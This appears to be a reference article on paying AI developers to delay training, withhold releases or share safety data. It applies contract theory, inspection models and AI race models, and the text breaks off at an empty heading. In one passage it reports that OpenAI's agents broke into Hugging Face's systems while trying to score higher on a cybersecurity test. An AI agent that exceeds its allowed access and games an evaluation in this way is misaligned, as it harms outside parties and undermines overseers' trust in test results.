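# Paying AI developers to withhold capabilities or share safety data

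## What is bought, who pays and why a developer might accept

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models, and a frontier developer is one that trains the most capable of them. These companies decide largely for themselves what to build, when to sell it and how much to tell outsiders about its dangers. Governments normally influence these decisions through rules and penalties, but they could also pay. A government, a charitable foundation or another developer might offer a developer money if it left some capability unbuilt or unsold for a time, or shared information about the safety of its models. For AI this remains a proposal, but developers already do both things without pay, and those cases give a fair idea of what a payer would be buying.

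### A withheld capability and shared safety data

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. Withholding it can mean not training a model that would have it, not releasing a model that already has it, or not publishing research that would help others build it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a current example of a developer delaying training. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its most advanced new model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more, as UA.News reports in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller experiments continue during the delay. A payer who wanted a longer delay could offer a sum for each additional month.

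OpenAI largely withheld GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. At the Trump administration's request, it limited the finished model to customers approved by the US government (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The usual precedent for not publishing research dates from the 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Grace (2022) cites their effort in *Let's think about slowing down AI* and imagines a journal that would verify a result, announce only that it exists, record who found it first and distribute funding to the scientists who take part.

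The developer's cost varies a good deal among these options. A company that does not train a model saves the computing bill but forgoes the model's earnings and its help in building the next one. A company that trains a model and keeps it off the market has already paid that bill and also loses the sales. After the government's interventions in June, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, "wary of losing billions in revenue" to a similar order. The company can still use an unreleased model itself, though, so paying to keep it off the market does little for a payer worried about AI speeding up AI research. Holding back a paper may cost the company nothing, since secrecy also keeps the method from rivals. The scientists lose the credit, which is why Grace's journal records who made a discovery first.

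How a payer can check compliance also depends on what it is buying. Frontier training needs large clusters of chips, which inspectors can look for. But algorithms improve, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a computing limit set to catch a dangerous model today would have to be 27 times lower in three years to catch an equally capable one. Release is easier to observe because it is public, but a payer cannot see how a company uses a model internally. With unpublished research, a payer may be unable to tell a secret discovery from no discovery at all. Checking would require someone on site, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors with physical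 access to the companies and permission to read their internal messages.

The other good is safety data, which covers test results, incident reports, risk assessments and safety methods that a developer could keep private. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the US Commerce Department, early access to their new models. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* adds that the companies would reportedly hand over some models with safeguards reduced or switched off, so that testers could see what the models can do. The testers' findings are safety data, as is a developer's internal log of times a model did something it should not have.

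### Why the market supplies too little of either

In most industries a company that sells dangerous products loses customers and sometimes lawsuits. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that this pressure is weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, just as airline passengers cannot judge flight software, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought anything, which economists call a negative externality. The paper's example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which put pedestrians at risk as well as drivers.

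Suppose, as an invented example, that a new capability would bring its developer $2 billion in profit and cause $5 billion in expected harm, $1 billion of which would fall on the developer through lawsuits and lost reputation. Going ahead would leave the developer $1 billion better off and everyone else $4 billion worse off, ignoring whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. A payer acting for everyone else could offer the developer somewhat more than $1 billion to hold back, and both sides would benefit. The case for paying depends on the gap between the developer's gain and everyone else's loss, and on someone being able to estimate it.

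A developer's opportunity cost is the profit it gives up by complying. This includes lost sales and, Askell and colleagues add, the loss of a lead over rivals. A lead can attract scarce talent and customers who find it troublesome to switch. The argument assumes what economists call a safety-performance tradeoff, in which resources spent on safety can't be spent on capability, and vice versa. Askell and colleagues also note that a lead may not matter much, because later companies can copy the pioneer's research and often do better. If that holds for AI, a delay costs developers less than they fear, and a payer could buy it more cheaply.

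The problem with safety data is different. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, describes the "appropriability problem", in which a firm pays to develop a new safety technique and shares it, and its competitors then use it for free. Arbel offers a hopeful counterexample in Volvo, which opened its three-point seat belt to other carmakers in 1959 and built a famous brand on safety. But customers cannot see most safety work on AI models the way car buyers can see a seat belt, so a developer can expect less reputational benefit from sharing it. Developers have even more reason to withhold reports of failures, which critics, litigants and rival sales teams can use against them.

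Besides the money, a developer might accept because its leaders already want to slow down. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

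Such people hold back partly because they fear that rivals will carry on. In a true prisoner's dilemma that fear is decisive, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, doubts that AI fits this pattern. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The risk of human extinction is 50% if one's own country gets there first, 60% if the competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its competitor to rush has reason to rush, and a country that expects it to wait has reason to wait. Where developers see their position this way, a payer has to make waiting look safe, which may cost less than matching the whole value of the technology. The example doesn't show how to deal with a competitor who thinks the risk is imaginary.

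A payment that satisfies a developer's board may still leave its researchers poorer and inclined to go elsewhere. Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares, and a commenter on the forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* observed that those shares would lose much of their value if the company stopped capability work.

### The parts of a contract

A contract to withhold capabilities or share safety data needs a payer, a unit, a baseline, a condition, a way to check compliance and a remedy for breach. Two invented contracts, one for each purpose, illustrate these parts.

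| Part | Withheld capability | Safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | A government | A foundation |
| Unit | One month of delay in training | One incident report |
| Baseline | The start date in the developer's own plan | The reports it already publishes |
| Condition | No training run above an agreed amount of computation | A complete report within 30 days of the incident |
| Check | Inspectors read the records of the developer's chips | An auditor compares the reports with internal logs |
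| Remedy for breach | The developer repays the money | No fee, and repayment of earlier fees if the auditor finds omissions |

Both are conditional payments, made only if the inspector or auditor finds that the developer has met the condition. Both are also per-unit payments, with a fixed sum for each month or report. A clawback is the payer's right to take money back after a breach.

A clawback is of little use if the developer has spent the money or refuses to return it, so a contract might put the sum in escrow, an account that an independent third party controls. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines escrow as a way for the United States to make promises of restraint to other countries, but is doubtful about it, because any sum that politicians would agree to lock up might look trivial to a country that had acquired powerful AI. A contract with a company would have the same weakness,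 because a developer close to building a sufficiently valuable model could forfeit the deposit and carry on.

The baseline, what the developer would have done without the payment, is the hardest part to establish because nobody can observe it. Published policies are a poor guide to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers on whether they had clearly committed to halting development when their safeguards fall short. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less.

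Additionality is the part of the paid-for behavior that would not have happened without the payment. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it would delay pretraining by more than a month, so a payer who bought a six-week delay in November would have got at most a week or two for its money. Hidden information is what the developer knows before signing and the payer does not. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the Anthropic delay, remarks that nobody outside the company ever saw the original start date. (The post does accept that something moved, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.)

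Hidden action is what the developer does after signing that the payer can't see. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time but, according to Arbel, gave the team 1% to 2%.

Leakage occurs when the withheld activity moves to someone who is not paid. If an American company keeps a model off the market, its foreign customers may turn to a Chinese one. Permanence means that the restraint outlasts the payments. A developer paid to delay a training run for six months can start it in the seventh, with newer chips.

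### Who has suggested paying

The early proposals were to pay researchers rather than companies. *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a 2022 forum post, suggested giving the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Anyone whose solution the specialists could not refute would get a further $100 million. The author expected and wanted them to fail, because a thousand eminent people who had tried and failed would be far more likely to tell others the problem was real. The cost would be about $1 billion.

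Commenters argued that nobody could define a solution precisely enough to settle a dispute over the prize. Employers would object to losing staff for three months, and could point to employment contracts that gave no right to such leave. The offer might also persuade more people that powerful AI was worth racing for. One commenter suggested buying whole companies instead, and another replied that starting with a handful of researchers would be a more sensible use of money.

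Pay in the industry has risen a lot since then. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wilkins in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much*, and rivals have offered hundreds of millions of dollars to a few stars. A million dollars for three months would still be a raise for the average OpenAI employee, but it would not tempt many of the people the post was aimed at. A later post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposes a pledge instead of payment. Researchers would stop capability work for some months once enough colleagues at every frontier developer had promised the same. The obstacles it lists include lost income and lost jobs, which a payer could compensate for. They also include the 60 days that foreign researchers have to find a new visa sponsor after losing a job, a problem that money does less to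 solve.

The argument for rewarding companies is more recent. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, wrote in April 2026 that the US government opposed mandates, and that rewards such as tax credits for safety research or preference in government purchasing could be adopted where rules could not. He did not propose paying anyone to stop development, and wrote that one advantage of such rewards is that they do not slow it. His case therefore supports paying for safety data much better than paying for delay.

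His political premise has also weakened. In June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two new models, and the company took both offline. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system, although the government had not published its framework. A government that can get a release postponed by asking has little reason to pay for the delay. This argument does not extend to training, since the June interventions concerned only who could use finished models.

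As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a signed contract that pays a frontier developer to withhold a capability. OpenAI limited its release in June because the government asked. Anthropic shut off its models to comply with an order, and it delayed its next training run by its own choice. The companies that opened their models to government testers did sign agreements, but Engadget mentions no payment. The closest thing to paid abstention is a noncompete clause in employment contracts. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, puts some departing senior researchers on paid leave for up to a year to keep them from working for competitors, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

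## The payment contract between one payer and one developer

Paying a developer to withhold a capability works only if the developer is better off signing than refusing and, once it has signed, better off complying than cheating. Economists call these the participation condition and the compliance condition, and together they set the lowest payment that will work.

### The smallest payment that works

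Let G be the profit the developer expects from the capability, and let P be a payment it receives at the end of the contract if inspectors have found no breach. Let q be the chance that inspectors catch a developer that cheats, and F the fine it then pays. Assume that a cheater keeps G even when caught, because it still knows how to build the model.

A developer that refuses the contract earns G, and one that signs and complies earns P, so it will sign only if P is at least G. A developer that signs and cheats earns G, collects P if it escapes and pays F if it doesn't. On average that comes to G + (1 − q)P − qF. For honesty to pay at least as well, P must be no smaller than this sum, which simplifies to:

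q(P + F) ≥ G

The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it gains.

Suppose the capability is worth $400 million to the developer (G). With an even chance of detection and no fine, a developer that cheats expects to lose half of the payment P, so P must be $800 million to make that loss equal G. A fine of $300 million lowers the required payment to $500 million, and a fine of $400 million lowers it to $400 million. Larger fines don't lower it further, because the developer won't sign for less than G.

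A $400 million payment with no fine would cover the developer's loss, but it would mainly attract developers that meant to cheat. An honest developer would earn $400 million, the same as if it refused, while a cheat would average $600 million.

Better inspection can replace a fine. If inspectors raised the chance of detection from 50% to 80%, the payment with no fine would fall from $800 million to $500 million, so the payer would save money as long as the improvement cost less than $300 million. Whether inspectors can reach 80% is a technical question that depends on what the developer has promised not to do.

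Suppose inspectors also wrongly accuse an honest developer 5% of the time. The gap between a cheater's chance of punishment and an honest developer's narrows from 50 points to 45, and the payment needed alongside a $300 million fine rises from $500 million to about $589 million. The cheapest contract becomes a payment of about $444 million with a fine of the same size. Any heavier fine raises the payment, because the payer has to compensate an honest developer for the risk of being wrongly fined. Much incentive theory treats rewards and penalties as interchangeable, as P and F are in the formula. *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2021) qualifies this for cases where enforcers make mistakes and people can opt out of the scheme, both of which apply to a voluntary contract with an AI developer.

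### Money up front

The developer also faces a risk. Once it has withheld a capability for the agreed months, the payer already has what it wanted and may not pay. Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, mentions villagers in Solomon Islands who agreed to protect bottlenose dolphins for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. They received little of the money and killed as many as 900 of the animals. A cautious developer will ask for part of the payment at signing.

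Money that the payer can't recover gives the developer no incentive to comply, because an honest developer and a cheat both keep it. Suppose the payer splits the $800 million into $300 million at signing and $500 million at the end, with no fine. A cheat now risks only the final $500 million. With even odds of being caught, that is an expected loss of $250 million against a gain of $400 million, so cheating yields $950 million on average, compared with $800 million for honesty. To make honesty pay as much as cheating, the payer must either offer the full $800 million at the end, on top of the advance, or be able to recover the advance. An advance does help a seller who cannot afford to comply without it, but this matters more for poor farmers than for a company that can raise billions from investors. Escrow addresses both sides' fears if the sum is large enough.

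The usual clawback makes a participant who quits repay everything it has received. Kim, Lichtenberg and Newburn show in *Payments and penalties in ecosystem services programs* that this is a poor design for contracts with landowners, because the penalty grows over the contract while the payer's potential loss falls. Their optimal penalty equals the net future benefit that the payer loses when the landowner quits, so it shrinks over time.

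Suppose a payer buys a twelve-month delay for $50 million a month and values it at $80 million a month. Under the usual rule, a developer that quits after one month repays $50 million, and one that quits after eleven repays $550 million. Under the alternative, it owes $330 million after one month (eleven lost months at a net benefit of $30 million each) and $30 million after eleven. The alternative suits a payer that is buying time, because that payer keeps the benefit of the months already delivered. It is much less suitable for a payer that wants the capability never to exist, because a breach in the eleventh month is then nearly as bad as one in the first, and the penalty should hardly fall over time.

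### Paying by the month

The payer can set a price for each unit of delay, such as a month. Suppose successive months of delay cost the developer $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million, because customers leave and rivals catch up. If the payer offers $50 million a month, the developer will delay as long as the next month costs it no more than that. It therefore delays for five months, which costs it $150 million, and receives $250 million.

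The payer spends the extra $100 million because it pays the same rate for every month. At $40 million a month, the developer would have delayed four months for $160 million. The fifth month adds $90 million to the total because it requires a rate of $50 million, which also applies to the first four months.

Now suppose the developer had already planned to wait two months, perhaps because its new chips were late. The payer can't see this and pays $250 million for all five months, including $100 million for the two that would have happened anyway. It gets only three extra months of delay, at about $83 million each. Those three months cost the developer $120 million, so it makes $130 million on the contract. It profits more because it had planned to wait longer than the payer thought.

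### When the payer does not know the developer's costs

These sums depend on the payer knowing what delay costs the developer, but usually only the developer knows, and it has reason to exaggerate. Ferraro (2008), in *Asymmetric information and contract design for payments for environmental services*, describes the same problem with landowners, who use their private information as a source of market power. Economists use the term information rent for the extra amount a seller receives this way, above the least it would have accepted.

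Suppose the payer doesn't know which of two kinds of developer it faces. One kind has the costs above. Each month costs the other kind twice as much, so two months cost it $60 million and five cost it $300 million. The payer could offer a lump sum for five months, a monthly rate, or a short menu of contracts from which the developer picks one.

| Offer | Developer with low costs | Developer with high costs |
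|---|---|---|
| $150 million for five months | Accepts and just covers its costs | Refuses |
| $300 million for five months | Accepts and keeps $150 million | Accepts and just covers its costs |
| $50 million a month | Delays five months for $250 million | Delays two months for $100 million |
| Menu: $190 million for five months or $65 million for two | Takes five months | Takes two months |

With the menu of contracts, the payer gets the same delays as with the monthly rate for less money. The menu works because neither developer gains by choosing the contract meant for the other. The low-cost developer makes a profit of $40 million on the long contract and would make $35 million on the short one, while the high-cost developer would lose $110 million on the long one.

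Ferraro gives an example with larger differences in cost. A payer wants a landowner to keep habitat in perfect condition, which scores 100 for quality. This costs some landowners $200 and others $20,000. If the payer cannot tell them apart, they will all claim the higher cost. Offering a choice between $382 for a quality of 100 and $201 for a quality of 10 leads each kind to choose a different contract. But low-cost landowners still receive $182 more than their costs, and high-cost landowners provide only a tenth of the quality. Making the $201 contract more generous would tempt low-cost landowners to take it.

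To design a menu, the payer needs a good idea of the developer's possible costs. If the real costs were three times the low ones, two months would cost the developer $90 million and it would refuse both contracts in the table, though the monthly rate would still buy one month. Ferraro knew of no working farm-conservation scheme that used menus. The payer needs to know less to run an auction, because bidders reveal their costs by competing, but auctions need many bidders and there are few frontier developers. Ferraro's simplest remedy, looking for signs of cost that a seller can't easily fake, transfers best. For a developer, these might be signed chip orders, data-centre leases or the launch dates in its customers' contracts.

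Some theoretical results favor the plain monthly rate. *Simple and Approximately Optimal Contracts for Payment for Ecosystem Services* (Li, Ashlagi and Lo, 2023) models a forest owner who privately knows its baseline, the amount of forest it would keep without payment. All-or-nothing contracts, which pay only if the owner meets a set target, do well when the forest is worth either a great deal or very little to the payer. In between, they can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best possible contract. A per-unit price guarantees at least half of what the best contract would achieve, and the payer can calculate that price without knowing how likely each baseline is. This helps a payer who cannot tell when a developer meant to start training. The guarantee applies only when the payer can buy part of what is on offer, such as three months of delay instead of five. It does not cover keeping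 a model unreleased, because withholding half a model is worth nothing to the payer.

*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) studies a related simple contract, in which the agent receives a fixed share of the payer's reward. This contract falls far short of the best one only when the agent has many possible actions and both the rewards and the costs vary hugely. Unlike most industries, frontier AI may well meet all three conditions, since a developer's projects range from a slightly better chatbot to systems that could speed up AI research.

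### Random inspections

So far q has been fixed, but a payer chooses how often to inspect, and inspections cost money. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) makes this choice part of the contract. A payer, called the principal in the paper, hires a company and pays it a share of the value it produces. The company decides how hard to work and whether to spend extra on safety. If it skips the safety work, there is some chance of a harmful side effect, in which case it receives nothing. The payer may also send an inspector at random, who learns only whether the company did the safety work, not how hard it worked otherwise. A company that fails the inspection also goes unpaid. In the model, a side effect is an infinite loss for the payer, so the payer never chooses a contract under which the company would skip the safety work.

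Without inspections, this contract fails when harms are rare. Suppose the project is worth $1 billion, the safety work costs $50 million, and skipping it causes a disaster 1% of the time. Even if the payer handed over the whole $1 billion, the company would lose only $10 million on average by skipping work that costs $50 million. Fallah and Jordan prove that, in general, no payment proportional to the project's value will secure safe conduct without inspections if the chance of a side effect is smaller than the cost of safety divided by the project's greatest value. The AI disasters that worry people most are of this kind, severe and, one hopes, improbable.

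With inspections, the payer can pay less by inspecting more. In the same example, if skipping safety changes nothing else the company does, the payer needs to inspect about 9% of the time when the company receives half of the value, and about 19% when it receives a quarter. When inspections become more expensive, the payer does best to inspect less and pay more. When safety work becomes more expensive, the payer also does best to pay more, but the best rate of inspection can go up or down, because the higher pay already gives the company more to lose.

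Fallah and Jordan then give the payer several companies and a fixed number of inspectors. Even when the companies are identical, inspecting them equally is not always best. In one example, a company inspected 10 percentage points above the minimum rate is worth more than 3 units to the payer, while a company inspected 5 points above it is worth less than 1.3. Two companies at the lower rate are together worth less than 2.6, so the payer does better by giving one of them all the extra inspections. The result is more troubling when inspection costs differ. In this case, half the companies are cheap to inspect and half are expensive, but they are otherwise alike. If there are enough companies, and generous pay alone could keep each one safe, the payer stops inspecting the expensive half and relies on higher pay instead. A company can therefore escape inspection, and earn more, by making itself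 hard to inspect. A payer could guard against this by requiring access for inspectors in the contract, so that a developer who keeps poor records forfeits the payment.

The model fits a contract to buy AI services better than a contract that pays for a delay. A government that buys services receives something of value that it could share with the developer, but one that pays for a delay has no revenue to share and would have to offer a fixed sum. The model also assumes that an inspection always uncovers the truth, but an inspector at an AI company might look in the wrong place.

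### What the contract leaves unmeasured

Inspectors check what the contract names, but the developer also does many other things. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why strong rewards can do harm in this situation. In their opening example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores would work harder on the basic skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a geography teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her students the test answers.

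Their central result concerns a building contractor who can spend time on something the owner can measure, such as finishing on schedule, or on something the owner can't, such as attention to detail. For a flat fee, the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how the time is divided, so the owner can ask for both. If the owner adds any bonus for punctuality, contractors spend all their time on the schedule. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract therefore has no bonus. This holds even when the contractor doesn't mind risk, although dislike of risk is the usual reason for avoiding strong incentives.

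Suppose a payer rewards a developer for each month without a large training run. Inspectors can count the chips in use, but they will find it harder to tell whether the researchers have switched to better algorithms or many small experiments that lead to the same capability. The payment makes large runs more costly to the developer but leaves these substitutes as attractive as before. Paying for each incident report has a similar flaw, because it rewards the number of reports rather than the work of investigating what went wrong.

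Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the payer can weaken the reward for the measured task or restrict the competing activity directly, as employers do when they limit outside work. The payer can also split the job, giving strong incentives to people with measurable tasks and a salary to people with unmeasurable ones. A developer might get a bonus for postponing a run, for example, while a separate safety team gets a fixed grant. Their theory also implies that if building a good incident log makes it easier to fix the underlying faults, paying for the log encourages the repairs too. Paying for an empty gesture has no such benefit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that shielding companies from liability in return for shallow audits would be worse than doing nothing for almost everyone concerned.

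### Does payment reward whoever threatens the most harm?

A payer who buys restraint pays more to a developer with more to give up, so the developer has a reason to look dangerous. The mildest way to do this is to exaggerate what it would have done without the payment. A company that plans to start training in March can announce a January start and collect two months' payment for keeping to its real schedule. At $50 million a month, it could spend $30 million on early chip orders to make the January date convincing and still keep $70 million.

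Worse, a company might build something in order to be paid for shelving it. Suppose a capability would cost $100 million to develop and bring in only $60 million, so nobody would build it. If payers are known to offer $150 million for shelving such capabilities, a company can build it, shelve it and make $50 million. The payer has then paid to remove a danger that its own offer created. Critics made the same charge against payments for destroying the industrial gas HFC-23. Buyouts can have a similar effect when people expect them. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) argue in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* that after governments pay to remove fishing boats, new capacity gradually returns.

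In Harstad's model, a buyer wants a forest to stay standing, and its owner is tempted to cut it down. If the owner were certain that the buyer was about to pay, the owner would wait, and the buyer would have no reason to hurry. If the owner were certain to cut, the buyer would rush to pay, and the owner would then wait. Neither situation can last, so in the outcome Harstad derives, the buyer pays with some probability in each period and the owner cuts with some probability. The forest is therefore sometimes lost even though the buyer values it more than the owner does.

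Suppose a developer could earn $400 million from a capability today, and a payer may at any time offer $500 million to have it withheld. If waiting a month costs the developer 1% of the capability's value, or $4 million, a 4% monthly chance of the extra $100 million is just enough to make up for it. If the developer raises the capability's value to $450 million and the price stays the same, waiting costs $4.5 million for a chance at only $50 million more, so the chance has to be 9%. In Harstad's equilibrium the payer does become more likely to make an offer in this way, so a developer that makes its capability more profitable can expect to sell its restraint sooner. It gains nothing by making restraint more valuable to the payer.

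The payer has some defences. It can fix the baseline at a past date, before anyone knew payments were coming, and refuse to pay for projects begun later. It can pay for a broad kind of restraint, such as staying below a computing limit, instead of bidding for individual capabilities. It can also insist on hard evidence of the original plan, although Harstad's developer would respond by producing that evidence, at a cost. These rules work best for one-off payments. A government that has paid to stop one dangerous model will struggle to convince developers that it won't pay to stop the next. The objection therefore counts heavily against a standing fund that buys up capabilities on request, and much less against a single payment to postpone a run for which the developer had already signed contracts.

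Harstad also compares buying restraint permanently with renting it period by period. Renting does better only if the buyer gains relatively little from conservation, the owner gains a lot from cutting the forest, and the buyer would find it expensive to guard. A purchased AI model is hard to guard because its files can be copied, which favors renting. But a payer who fears a catastrophe values restraint very highly, which favors buying the rights outright.

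### Shouldn't those who create a risk pay for it?

Many people will dislike the idea because it pays a company to stop endangering others. The usual principle for pollution is that the polluter pays, through a tax, a fine or a lawsuit. In the invented example from the opening section, a developer with $2 billion to gain and $5 billion of harm to cause would hold back without being paid if it had to pay for all of the harm.

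Threats also have a practical advantage over rewards. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010) point out in *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* that a reward must be paid every time someone complies, while a threat that works costs nothing and can be reused. A government that rewarded ten developers at $400 million each would spend $4 billion. A credible threat of a fine could secure the same conduct from all ten without the fine ever being collected.

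But fining a developer requires power over it. A foundation has no such power, and neither does a government worried about a company in another country, so they can only pay or do nothing.

Even a government with power over the developer may have reasons to pay. In *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013) find that rewards are better than penalties when the situation is too complex for lawmakers to know what to demand of whom, or when the law demands much more of some people than of others, so that penalties would impoverish those few. An order to a single company to shelve its main product resembles the second case, under which they also discuss compensating property owners. The argument for paying is weaker when a rule binds every developer equally.

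Charging developers for harm also works poorly when they and society disagree about how likely the harm is. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. Suppose society puts the chance of a $5 billion disaster at 10% and the developer puts it at 1%. If the developer must pay for the full damage afterwards, it expects to pay $50 million, while society would want it to expect $500 million. A payment avoids this problem because $400 million is worth the same to a developer whatever it thinks of the danger. Instead of payments, Guerreiro and colleagues propose a regulator that either approves a model or first requires a limited trial and uses the results to decide on full release.

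*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) offers the most direct comparison for AI. In its model, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot, and those firms suffer when it misbehaves. The provider can pay for safety training that benefits all of them, and each firm can add its own. The provider tends to spend too little because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Fines and audits raise safety spending and cost the public only their administration, but they cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits at public expense. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the results are useful for deciding how to pay for routine safety work but offer little guidance on paying a developer to withhold a dangerous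 capability.

Tsoy also mentions that the subsidy could be financed by taxing the companies that benefit from it, which would meet part of the objection. The industry would then pay for its own restraint, while each developer would still gain by complying. Only a government can collect such a tax, so a foundation paying a developer would still be spending its donors' money.

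## Paying one developer while its rivals keep going

A contract between one payer and one developer leaves out the developer's rivals. Rivals that learn of the contract may slow down, carry on as before or speed up, and the amount of safety the money buys depends on how they react. Economists study such reactions with race models, in which each developer chooses how fast and how carefully to work, given what it expects the others to do. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own, and ask how an outside payer would shift it.

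### Cheaper computing for one developer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, consider a payer who can lower the price of computing power, as a government might by subsidizing cloud services. Each developer buys as much computing as it likes and divides it between performance, which helps it win the race, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Let C be the computing it spends on performance and S the computing it spends on safety. Then:

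performance: p = B × C^β

safety: s = A × S^α ÷ p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly results grow with computing. Safety is expressed as odds, so s = 9 means that the developer has a 90% chance of not causing a disaster. The exponent θ is the strength of the safety-performance tradeoff. When it is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe. Each developer tries to maximize its payoff:

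u = σw − (1 − σ)d − r(S + C)

Here w is the developer's share of total performance in the race and also its chance of winning a prize worth 1. The chance that no developer causes a disaster is σ. If there is a disaster, the prize is cancelled and every developer loses d, whoever caused it. The last term is the developer's computing cost at price r.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of $10 billion, and a disaster would cost each of them $5 billion. Each has a 90% chance of staying safe. Either can move some computing from safety to performance, which lowers its chance of staying safe to 85% and, if its rival doesn't do the same, raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The computing bill is the same either way, so the table leaves it out.

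| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | $3.10 billion | $1.89 billion |
| Developer cuts corners | $3.42 billion | $2.23 billion |

Cutting corners pays better whatever the rival does, so both developers do it. Each ends up with $2.23 billion instead of the $3.10 billion it would have if neither did, and the chance of a disaster rises from 19% to 28%. If a disaster would cost each developer more than $13 billion, neither would cut corners, so there would be no need to pay them not to.

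The effect of cheaper computing depends on θ. A developer that doubles both kinds of computing multiplies its safety odds by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 7.6 to 1, because the added capability raises the risk more than the extra safety work lowers it. With θ at 0.5, the odds rise to about 10.7 to 1. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a lower price for all of them reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β and increases it if θ is smaller. Nobody knows which case describes frontier AI. The evidence Jensen and colleagues cite is one 2022 experiment, in which helpful and harmless language models improved with size at similar rates.

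A small discount on computing for one developer makes a disaster more likely unless θ is low. The developer spends part of the saving on performance, which makes its own system harder to secure, and its rival has to take more risks to keep up. A very large discount makes a disaster almost impossible, because the rival can no longer compete and the favored developer can use its cheap computing for safety. A payer that can afford only a small discount may therefore do harm. The result for large discounts assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that values better AI for its own sake would keep pushing performance even after its rival could no longer compete.

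The payer could also choose whether to help the leader or the laggard. Jensen and colleagues tested a case in which one developer is twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and the payer halves the price for one of them. When the tradeoff is strong, helping the leader is safer than helping the laggard, because widening the gap takes pressure off the leader, while narrowing it makes both hurry. When the tradeoff is very strong, helping neither is safest. When it is weak, helping the laggard can be better.

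### Supporting the more careful developer

In the model, supporting whichever developer takes safety most seriously, as a foundation would probably want to, often backfires. Jensen and colleagues tried cases in which one developer expects a disaster to cost it twice as much as its rival does. In many of them, a discount for the less worried developer produced more safety than the same discount for the more worried one. A more worried developer that falls behind will not give up much safety to catch up, but a less worried one will, and giving it the advantage removes its reason to hurry.

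The result can change if being careful means believing that safety is hard to achieve. Supporting the careful developer is then better if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the rival is only somewhat overconfident, the discount may do more good if the rival gets it.

*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, one of a series of posts on the same model, finds that the surprising result holds even for a careful developer that is also better at safety work. The post suggests this is likely because every developer in the model can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race, and a developer that falls behind takes more risks instead of dropping out. The post contrasts this with *Racing to the Precipice*, an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which only the leader can cause a disaster and a developer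 with no chance of leading quits. The case for supporting the careful developer is therefore stronger if a company in second or third place poses little danger.

### Attaching conditions to the money

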